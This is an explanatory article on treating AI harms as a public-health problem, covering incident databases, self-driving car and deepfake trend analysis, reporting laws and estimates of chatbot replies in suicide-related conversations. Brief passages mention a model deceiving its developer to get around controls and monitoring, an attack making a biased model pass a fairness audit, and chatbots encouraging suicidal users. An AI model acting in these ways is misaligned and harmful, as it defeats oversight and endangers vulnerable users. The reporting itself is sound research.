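# Public health and epidemiological approaches to harms from AI

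## How public health measures and prevents harm

Public health is the organised effort to protect the health of whole populations rather than treat one patient at a time. Its main science is epidemiology, the study of who falls ill or gets hurt, where, when and why. Some researchers have recently proposed handling harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way. They would count the harms across a population, relate the count to how much people use the systems involved, and try to prevent harm at several stages. The harms vary widely and include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a fraudster cloning a voice, and a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user.

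More than a billion people use AI systems, and public lists of AI incidents (recorded events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm) grow every month. A longer list may mean that the systems have become more dangerous, or only that more people use them or that journalists write about them more. Epidemiologists have long faced the same ambiguity in disease statistics, and most of the methods AI researchers borrow from them are ways of dealing with it.

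### Counting cases

In public health, surveillance means continuously collecting and analyzing data on harm in a population in order to act on it. In the United States, for example, a doctor who diagnoses human rabies must phone the health authority immediately. Reports of such diseases go from the doctor to the city or county, then to the state, and each week from the state to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Officials usually wait for reports to come in, but during an epidemic they may call doctors to ask about cases, which epidemiologists call active surveillance. This tends to find more cases even if nobody new has fallen ill.

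Counting harms also requires a case definition, a fixed rule for what counts as an instance. CDC's *Principles of Epidemiology in Public Health Practice*, a training course, requires investigators to apply the rule uniformly and, in an outbreak, to specify time, place and person. If guests fall ill after a wedding dinner, the rule might be "anyone who ate there on Saturday and vomited before Tuesday". If one investigator also counts nausea and another does not, their totals are not comparable.

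Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, and the harm rate is the number of harms divided by exposure. Suppose that six people drown in a summer at a busy beach and two at a quiet one. If people took three million swims at the busy beach and 200,000 at the quiet one, the rates are two and ten drownings per million swims, so a swim at the quiet beach is five times as dangerous. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure, which for AI might be a mile driven, a user or a conversation. If each user talks to a chatbot more, harm per user can rise while harm per conversation falls.

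A harm, whether mild or severe, is endemic when it continues at a steady level in a population. Lumen Learning's *The Language of Epidemiologists* gives the example of malaria in parts of Brazil. An epidemic is a rise above the expected level, and the CDC definition covers injuries as well as diseases. Influenza deaths rise every winter in the northern hemisphere, so a winter rise alone is not an epidemic. Oregon State University's *The Language of Epidemiologists* describes a seasonal threshold that the CDC calculates from the previous five years, and only deaths above it count as epidemic. Few AI harms have five years of comparable data, so their expected level is less certain. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless sorts AI incidents into phases based on the distinction between endemic and epidemic.

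Prevention has three levels, and Merck Manuals' *Three Levels of Prevention* gives everyday examples of each. Primary prevention stops a disorder from arising, as vaccination does. Secondary prevention finds it early, often before symptoms, as mammography does with breast cancer. Tertiary prevention limits the consequences of an existing disease, as when someone who has had a stroke takes aspirin to avoid a second. Public health workers also practise harm reduction, which makes a risky behaviour safer without requiring that it stop. *AI Governance* (Schmit et al., 2024) recommends harm reduction to those who write rules for AI.

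### What a count of reports contains

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that any raw count of AI incidents mixes three quantities: how much people use the systems, how often use leads to harm, and how likely a harm is to reach the record. As a formula:

reports = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

The figures in this example are invented.

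| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (uses) | 10 million | 30 million | × 3 |
| Harm rate | 20 per million uses | 10 per million uses | × 0.5 |
| Total harms | 200 | 300 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms reported | 10% | 20% | × 2 |
| Reports | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

Reports triple to 60, while total harm rises by half and the harm rate halves. A newspaper that saw only the report counts would probably announce that the technology had become three times as dangerous, when each use had become half as dangerous. But the counts alone cannot distinguish this case from a much worse one. If exposure had stayed at 10 million and the reported share at 10%, 60 reports would mean 600 harms and a tripled harm rate.

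Knowing the exposure is not enough to show how harm has changed. Reports divided by uses come to two per million in both years, so the technology looks unchanged, because the doubling in the share of harms reported exactly offsets the halving in harm. An analyst also has to know something about the reported share, or at least have grounds to think it stayed constant. If it did, it cancels when one year is divided by the other, and the trend is correct even though both totals are far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this cancellation when they argue that trends are more robust than absolute numbers, provided the method of measurement stays fixed. That condition is harder to accept for a subject that has just become news than for one that attracts little attention.

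The formula also takes for granted that each report stands for one real harm. Duplicates and false alarms break it from the other side.

### Diseases that spread and products that harm

Much of the vocabulary of epidemiology comes from the study of infectious diseases such as measles, which people can pass to those who have not caught them yet. An outbreak can therefore grow faster as cases increase, and a measure that protects one person, such as vaccination or contact tracing, also protects others.

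Lung cancer caused by smoking is not contagious. The number of cases depends on how many people smoke, how much and for how long, and remedies such as taxes, warnings and limits on sale act on the product and its use. Collisions with self-driving cars and bad answers from chatbots seem to be harms of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues compare AI systems to pathogens, but their comparison is about measurement and does not require the harm to be contagious. In both cases, the size of the exposed population is unknown, exposure is hard to observe, and reporting is patchy.

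Smoking also interests people who study AI because regulation came decades before scientists knew how tobacco smoke causes cancer at the molecular level. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published a case-control study, a design that compares the pasts of people who have a disease with those of people who do not. They then began the British Doctors Study, which followed a group of doctors over time. Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, summarises the result as a 9- to 30-fold increase in lung cancer risk among smokers, with a clear dose-response relationship, meaning that the risk rose steadily with the amount smoked. The US Surgeon General's report followed in 1964, and regulation came after it.

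Governments acted on tobacco before biologists understood the mechanism of harm, and the argument is that they can likewise act on AI before anyone understands the models' internals. Researchers cannot yet reliably trace why a large model produced a given output, and the tools for explaining outputs can mislead. Tempest-Walters cites an attack on SHAP, a method that assigns credit for an output to parts of the input. The attackers cut the apparent importance of a person's race by 90% without changing the model's behavior, and a biased model passed a fairness audit. Tempest-Walters would record each exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight standard fields, look for patterns across thousands of them, and later test whether the patterns predict bad outcomes. That test has not yet been done. In a small trial, the language model that does the scoring reproduced its own scores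 on a second run.

Doll and Hill's research on smoking and lung cancer shows that people can act on a harm without knowing its mechanism. But they knew how much their subjects smoked, and they had diagnoses and a comparison group of people without the disease. A list of AI incidents has only the cases, like a study of lung cancer patients with no data on how many healthy people smoked. The measurements themselves can also be unreliable. Tempest-Walters recalls that early cholesterol tests were too inconsistent for valid comparisons between populations, and that researchers could link cholesterol reliably to heart disease only after a CDC programme had brought more than 500 laboratories to a common standard.

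### The two main records of AI incidents

Few laws impose a general duty on companies to report AI incidents. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found such duties only in the European Union, California and, from 2027, New York. None of the three requires the reports to be made public, so researchers depend on two collections of incidents compiled mainly from news coverage.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit organisation. Anyone may submit a report of a harm or near harm. Human editors decide whether it describes an incident, and they group reports of the same event under one number. Most submissions are news articles, with some academic papers, court filings and social media posts. Of the 5,866 submissions that Mengesha and colleagues counted, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932. Most contributors pass on what they happen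 to read. This is passive surveillance, which relies on reports that people choose to send.

The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. In mid-November its newest entry was number 1828, but the total may be a little lower because that is a serial number. Each incident adds one to the count, however much harm it caused. Entries from that week include an autonomous bus in Japan that hit a stone wall and injured nobody, and a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

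The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which is almost entirely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into events, about 1,000 of which concern AI. A small language model discards the events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The software then classifies each article in the same way, and the majority classification can override the event's original label.

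In early December 2026 the OECD's *AIM* listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards combined, up from 14,530 in the spring, an increase of roughly 25 a day. The methodology page gives both 10 and 30 as the daily average, and the growth fits the higher figure better. More than a third of the spring total were hazards, and the threshold for a hazard is low. Recent ones include a speech by the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, about the risks of AI, and Tesla's plans for autonomous driving. The software does not always follow the case definition for incidents either. It classed a romance scam in Taiwan as an incident although bank staff had stopped it before the victim lost any money.

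The monitor can also list the same event more than once. It groups articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. Court cases and follow-up stories often come months later. The grouping can fail even within the four days. On 4 December 2026, the OECD list included the same fall in the price of Bitcoin twice, under two titles.

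Both collections share a more fundamental bias, because they can contain only what somebody wrote about. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Someone must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it, and pass the record to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The losses compound, so if seven in ten harms passed each of these six filters, about 12% would reach the database.

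Sudden and dramatic events are the most likely to be recorded. When a self-driving car kills someone, there is a date, a place, a victim and an investigator, and the news spreads if it happens in an English-speaking country. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a case at the other extreme, in which a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people from certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only one refusal. No one has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A database of tobacco harm compiled from the newspapers of 1950 would probably have had the same bias, with many fires started by cigarettes and very few cases of lung cancer.

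Media attention also shifts over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's contents into 14 themes and finds that their relative coverage changes, so the share of incidents that gets reported is unlikely to stay constant for any theme. It also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This measure corrects for the general boom in AI coverage, but it doesn't account for how much people are exposed to AI. For example, a run of stories about AI investment would lower incidents' share of the news even if people were no safer.

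Editors' choices also affect which incidents a database contains. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database (AIID) added from May to July 2026, including a dense cluster from Kosovo. Manipulated videos around an election there had led Atherton to search the local press and then work backwards through earlier cases that had received little or no attention abroad. In public health terms, this was a period of active surveillance. Atherton warns against treating the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs in Kosovo, but it does suggest how much a similar search might find in other countries with a small press.

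Mengesha and colleagues argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with some duplicates gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for totals, as long as the count excludes hazards. A lower bound is much less useful for trends, because it can rise when an editor spends some weeks covering Kosovo, even if harm has not increased.

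## Tracking self-driving car and deepfake incidents like outbreaks

Abraham and colleagues try to extract trends from these records anyway, partly because the public already wants them. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database (AIID) called fraud with deepfakes a default business model. (Deepfakes are synthetic images, videos or voices that imitate real people.) Four days later the *Guardian* reported this as the finding of a study. Abraham and colleagues would rather have a panel of experts use agreed definitions to declare what stage a harm has reached. Health agencies did something similar during the Covid-19 pandemic, when case counts were too incomplete for precise estimates but governments still had to act.

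### Six phases

| Phase | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident yet | Scan for early signs |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and few for the amount of use | Scan for early signs |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls | Investigate at once, require human review |
| Endemic and unmitigated | Incidents have settled at a persistently high rate | Investigate at once, tighten supervision, audit |
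| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but are less frequent and less severe | Keep enforcing the controls |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are few and mild | Watch for a relapse (this is the long-term goal) |

A harm can also move backwards, for instance from "endemic and mitigated" to "endemic and unmitigated" if the controls stop working.

Before assigning a phase, Abraham and colleagues correct the counts in up to three ways. Reports of incidents often arrive late, by an average of 170 days for self-driving cars, so the counts for recent months are too low. They first estimate the usual delay and scale up the recent counts, which epidemiologists call nowcasting. If only half of a month's incidents are normally reported by this point, a count of four becomes eight. They then divide by exposure, such as miles driven. Finally, for deepfakes, they estimate how the count varies with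 Google searches for the word and remove that variation. They skip this step for self-driving cars because they consider the bursts of coverage after fatal crashes too brief to distort the record.

A fixed rule then gives each month a phase based on the level of harm and its recent trend. The rule measures the level in standard deviations from that harm's own average (one standard deviation is roughly how far a typical month is from the average). "High" therefore means high for that harm, and two harms with the same label could differ a thousandfold in their number of victims. The rule also labels every month without incidents "no evidenced occurrence", even if people died the year before. Self-driving cars were in that phase for 57% of the months from July 2014 to February 2025, including many months after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

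### Self-driving cars and California's collision reports

California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions within ten days and miles driven once a year. Hardly any other AI harm has both a mandatory count and a measure of exposure, so these reports offer a rare chance to check a record based on news. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the AIID and compared those from 2019 onwards with the state's 793 collision reports.

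The two records barely matched. The AIID had at most four incidents a month, while the state's record had up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for a two-month delay in news coverage raised it to 0.199, still too weak to rule out chance.

The researchers also applied the phase rule to each record separately. The two results agreed in 15.3% of months, but luck alone would have produced agreement in 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

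kappa = (15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. This result understates the agreement a little, because the AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the two could not agree in those months. In the remaining months they agreed about a third of the time, compared with about a fifth by chance, which is still poor.

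The two records have different case definitions, so they would not match completely even if newspapers covered every collision. A language model sorted the AIID's incidents by topic, and the 75 incidents include allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a case involving the navigation app Waze and a wildfire, neither of which is a collision with a self-driving car. Some of the other incidents happened outside California.

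The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows more clearly what a news-based record can miss. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and Cruise paused its operations. Its reported collisions fell from six to eight a month to almost none. But incidents in the AIID were slightly more frequent in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in coverage. The increase could be chance, but the AIID did not reflect the sharp fall in Cruise's collisions. This also makes it harder to defend their decision not to correct the self-driving car data for media attention.

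They also calculated a harm rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, based on the 39 incidents the AIID recorded between December 2020 and November 2024 and the 23.4 million miles self-driving cars drove in California over that period. The rate fell over time while the raw count stayed flat, and they suggest that the incidents reflect the amount of driving rather than growing danger. That may be true, but the fall is not statistically significant, since chance would produce a trend at least this strong about 27% of the time if the true rate were constant (p = 0.274). The miles also come only from California, while the incidents come from elsewhere too. The rate therefore doesn't show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, who have about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

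Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone cannot determine a phase and that experts have to interpret them. In their abstract, they present the case study as showing that a panel of experts can do this, but they did the reasoning themselves and never convened an independent panel. They set aside Tesla's cars, which a human supervises, and concentrated on California. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mainly follow miles driven, and then read the reports for signs of new deployments. This gave them three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival (visible in a June 2022 incident), and Cruise's exit in October 2023. Of the breaks an algorithm found in California's collision counts, the closest to the two Cruise dates were in December 2021 and August 2023.

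That is a reasonable reading of events but a weak test of expert judgment. The people making the judgment already had California's data, and they assumed that the cars were not getting more dangerous, when a regulator would want to find out whether they were. They acknowledge that they identified changes in deployment rather than in risk. A better test would give independent experts only the AIID's records and compare the phases they identify with phases based on the state's data.

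### Deepfakes

No official record of deepfakes exists to check the method against. Abraham and colleagues analyzed 296 AIID incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 with an algorithm that looks for dates when the average level changes. After the corrections, the main change came in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts rose sharply. The level then stayed 0.43 standard deviations above average for 43 months, but no single month was high enough to count as an outbreak.

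This result depends heavily on the measure of exposure. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or see, so the researchers used stars, which are roughly bookmarks, on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They added up the stars of eight deepfake programs and halved each star's weight every two years. This probably tracks programmers' interest in free tools quite well, but it misses people who use commercial apps, and one fraudster can make thousands of fakes without starring anything. The eight programs were the most popular as of December 2025, so any tool that was popular in 2018 and has since disappeared is missing, which would make early exposure look too small.

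The problem is most visible in the final months. From February to September 2025, the AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than ever before, but the stars had grown so quickly that the corrected level was back near its average. When the researchers had the algorithm divide the period more finely, the phase rule labelled these months "rare and mitigated". They say it is unclear whether the risk has returned to normal or the stars have grown faster than the incidents. With this finer division, the raised level also lasts only 25 months, starting in January 2023.

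The label for the 43 months is doubtful too. Under the six-phase rule, the period is "endemic and mitigated", because the level is moderate and drifts slightly downwards. Abraham and colleagues instead report the result of a simpler three-phase scheme, "endemic and unmitigated". They call this the more conservative choice, since they know of no outside measure that has reduced the risk from deepfakes at a structural level. They may be right, but they are replacing the output of their own rule with a judgment, and this changes the advice to officials from keeping up existing controls to investigating at once.

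It is also somewhat at odds with their finding that risk fell sharply after a TikTok policy of August 2020. That finding is fragile, though, because the AIID was recording only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time. The three months before the policy and the three months after it would together have contained one or two incidents.

The explanation for the break has a more basic problem with dates. Abraham and colleagues link March 2022 to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, programs that swap faces in pictures and videos. But in their own list of programs, they write that Roop triggered a viral explosion in 2023, and they give no evidence that FaceFusion came out earlier. Neither program can explain a rise that began before its release. The date of the break is also not very stable. It moved to February 2022 when they made the stars lose weight faster, and to September 2021 in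 a rerun with the original two-year half-life.

A break in 2023 would fit the tools better. But generative AI also became a major news story that year, and the researchers concede that no adjustment can fully separate an increase in harm from an increase in people looking for it. Some of the increase is probably real, since attention alone is unlikely to have raised the count from one incident every few months to 13 a month. It is unclear how much is real, and forecasts for the following year also varied widely, with three methods giving 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month. Mengesha and colleagues, using a different method, could not classify the trend in deepfake scams.

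### Contagion, recall and catastrophe

The phases of a pandemic follow an infection as it spreads and then runs out of people who can catch it, but one robotaxi hitting a bus does not cause other robotaxis to crash. If flu cases double in a week, epidemiologists have a reason to expect further growth. If deepfake incidents double, it may only mean that twice as many people used the tools. "Rapid expansion" therefore describes the recent past and is a much weaker forecast for AI incidents than for flu.

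Some AI harms come in clusters. A faulty software update could make many cars fail in the same week, but that is more like a batch of contaminated food than an epidemic, because all the cases have one source and removing it ends the outbreak. Such clusters are also hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question. Fraudsters who copy each other's methods are closer to contagion. A Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily makes another more likely, might detect this kind of spread. Abraham and colleagues considered using one but had too little data.

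Whether anyone can withdraw the product matters more for policy. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of the death in Arizona, and Cruise's pause cut its collisions almost to zero. A company that controls a fleet can stop it, and regulators know whom to call. But programmers had copied the main deepfake programs thousands of times before any authority tried to regulate them, and nobody can switch off the copies. Nobody can recall a virus either, so in this respect deepfake software is more like an infectious disease than self-driving cars are.

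Abraham and colleagues therefore recommend acting on services that many users depend on, such as cloud computing, online access to models, and the platforms that host them. The European Union's new ban on "nudifier" apps, which make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, also targets suppliers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the ban starts on 2 December 2026. The ban covers systems designed to make such images and systems that foreseeably produce them because they lack reasonable safeguards. It can keep an app off the market but can't delete copies already on people's computers.

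Unprecedented catastrophes are harder to track by counting, because there are no earlier incidents to count. A pandemic caused by a virus that someone designed with AI would stay in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase until the day it began. Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence in this phase doesn't show that a harm isn't occurring, but they suggest only passive scanning in response. That seems fine for a harm that starts small, but it is inadequate for one whose first occurrence could kill millions of people.

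In February 2026 the physician and epidemiologist Jay Varma, in *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, argued for preparing for AI catastrophes and everyday harms from AI together. Varma considers an extinction-level event from AI unlikely but not impossible, and is currently more worried about the effects of chatbots on mental health and suicide. Health agencies have always had to prepare for rare disasters while dealing with everyday harms, and Varma thinks AI now requires the same. For biological risks, Varma describes proposals such as vetting the users of biological AI models, restricting access to data on dangerous pathogens, and having a person screen orders for synthetic DNA, all of which can be done before a first incident. Varma's argument leaves open how to divide a budget between catastrophes and everyday harms, and incident counts can't be used to decide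 this when there are no recorded catastrophes to count.

Near misses could provide some of the missing evidence. A model that deceives its developer and gets caught may harm nobody, but the incident is still evidence about the risk of losing control of a later model. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

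### Who has to report incidents

Two American state laws cover a few near misses of this kind. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by a loss of control or by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to notify the state's emergency services office, but 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027 and, in its final form, uses California's definition of a reportable incident. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version was tied to much larger harms,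 such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The EU's AI Act covers more systems, but it mostly requires reports of harm that has already happened. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring, education and policing, must report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

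Regular reports under Article 73 will probably not begin before December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date of application, and the amending law from the Council of the EU (2026) does not list the article among the provisions it postpones. But the law does postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, along with most of their providers' duties, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Until then, a reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems has little to apply to, and the law firm Pinsent Masons counts incident reporting among the delayed rules.

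Even then there may be few of them, because systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that the EU considers a systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The amendment does not postpone this duty.

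None of the three laws requires publication, so researchers may never see the individual reports. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that national authorities in the EU must pass every serious incident on to the European Commission. The AI Office will also receive reports directly from the providers it supervises. The Commission could therefore have something close to a central register, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it has no mandate to combine the reports. Calculating harm rates would also require data on how much the systems are used. California already provides both incident reports and miles driven for self-driving cars.

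## Estimating harm in chatbot conversations about suicide

Nobody publishes equivalent figures for chatbots. Families in the United States have sued AI companies over the suicides of relatives, often teenagers, who had confided in a chatbot, sometimes in thousands of messages. A lawsuit can establish what happened to one person, but not how often such conversations go wrong or whether that rate has fallen. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate both from public data.

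### A question precise enough to count

Before looking at any data, the researchers write down a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. These parts determine the case definition and the unit of exposure. For chatbots, the researchers consider conversations in which US users seek support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and ask in how many of these per year an AI system encourages such thoughts or behavior, or fails to discourage them. A question about teenagers who died would match very few incidents in the databases.

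The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two periods, here 2024 and 2025, and grades the evidence. The best grade is for direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as mandatory crash reports. Without one, the analyst combines partial sources, and if those are too thin, asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst gives no estimate. The trends in exposure and in the harm rate then determine the trajectory:

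| | Harm rate rising | Harm rate falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating: protect those still exposed | Receding: continue as before |

If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is labelled "unclassifiable". The labels don't show how large a harm is, so a harm can be "mitigating" while the number of victims grows.

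Self-driving cars are an example of the method working with good data. US federal crash reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from roughly 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4, and the method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

### From weekly users to millions of conversations

For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues first searched the incident databases. In the AIID, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but its estimate of the harms in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, one about a statement by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and one about an assessment of chatbot characters designed to promote harm. In the OECD's monitor, matching entries rose from eight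 to 77. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They therefore built an estimate from other sources, starting with the number of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. To include other chatbots, the researchers divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. For January 2024 this gives

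140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 ≈ 34 million US users a week

and for December 2025 they arrive at about 243 million.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The researchers applied this rate to 34 million people, which gave 51,000 users a week. They counted one relevant conversation for each of these users and added up the weekly totals.

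Finally, they assumed a share of undesired replies for each of ChatGPT's default models. The share was 60% until July 2025 (mostly under GPT-4o), 20% in August and September (under the first version of GPT-5), and 8% after OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Those with undesired replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
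| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.55 |

The paper prints the last division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is right. More conversations went wrong in 2025, but any given conversation was much less likely to go wrong.

To allow for error, the researchers assumed that the harm totals could be off by a factor of two and the exposure totals by a factor of 1.5, then ran a simulation that drew random values from those ranges. The harm rate fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The method treats only the difference between the two, about 68%, as classifiable, which gives the published weights of 58.6% for "mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". The 58.6% is therefore deliberately cautious, and lower than the 82% simulated probability that the rate fell. The simulation varies harm and exposure independently, so in some draws the number of harmful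 conversations exceeds the total number of conversations.

If the number of users grew steadily between the published figures, conversations with undesired replies peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 110,000 in October, slightly fewer than in January 2024. The yearly totals don't show this fall, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a rise and reversal within a period. On their own assumptions, the fall probably made the claim that "absolute harm is increasing" out of date by the end of 2025.

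### Checking the estimate against its sources

The estimate of 243 million weekly chatbot users is probably too high, since only about 249 million American adults use the internet. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a survey in which 52% of Americans used chatbots weekly, which would be about 135 million adults. Dividing by traffic share counts people twice if they use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This inflates the totals for both harm and exposure but hardly affects the harm rate, because the number of users largely cancels out. Whether the rate fell depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of undesired replies.

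The 0.15% figure also has problems. It counts users, some of whom have several such conversations a week. It also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the researchers' question includes people seeking help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Both would make the estimate too low, while false alarms would make it too high. If OpenAI's detection system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors alone would account for two thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Mengesha and colleagues also apply this one figure from autumn 2025 to every month since January 2024, and to every other company's chatbot. Character.AI has far fewer users than ChatGPT but is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases.

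The shares of undesired replies come from more than 1,000 test conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to fail on them. The first GPT-5 failed to comply with the company's guidelines in 23% of them and the updated one in 9%, close to the 20% and 8% used in the estimate. OpenAI states that these error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 60% used for GPT-4o looks high. It doesn't appear in OpenAI's text, although some results are given only as graphs or relative changes. A team including Jared Moore, a doctoral student at Stanford, tested commercial chatbots in 2025 with simulated mental health scenarios, and according to Mills Rodrigo, the chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts 80% of the time. If 20% of replies were undesired in 2024 rather than 60%, the total for that year would be 800,000 conversations instead of 2.4 million.

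Hard tests can still show the trend accurately if they exaggerate every model's failures by the same factor. OpenAI estimates that undesired replies about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use, which is close to the 60% reduction implied by the assumed drop from 20% to 8%. But no estimate from real use supports the larger assumed drop, from 60% to 20% in August, and other tests found smaller improvements. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October update cut failures on two sets of self-harm tests by a little under half.

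These differences could change the classification. If nothing improved in August and the October update cut undesired replies by the clinicians' 52%, the harm rate for 2025 would be only about a fifth lower than for 2024, and the same simulation would put roughly 70% of the weight on "unclassifiable". The rate probably fell, since every published comparison suggests it did, but the size of the fall is much less certain than the table implies.

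An undesired reply also does not necessarily injure anyone. OpenAI counts a reply as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's guidelines, so the category could include a sympathetic answer that omits a crisis line as well as one that encourages suicide. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

### Counting people who were hurt

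In February 2026, the psychologists Kumari and Otermans wrote in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in a psychiatric journal, that there were no epidemiological or population-level studies of delusions linked to chatbots. Researchers in Denmark and Tennessee have looked for cases in patients' records.

The Danish team searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, these patients received treatment between September 2022 and June 2025, and staff wrote more than ten million notes about them. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made 38 patients worse, or about seven in 10,000. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel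 less lonely. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of chatbots. He also believes most cases never reach the records.

The OECD's monitor recorded the news of this study as a separate incident, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). Its summary mentions the 54,000 patients but not the 38.

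Zachary Bergson and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that they classified 28, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to using a chatbot. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI, so searching only for the word "ChatGPT" could have doubled the count. The chatbot had made existing symptoms worse in 64% of the 28 cases linked to use, and it rarely set off new symptoms.

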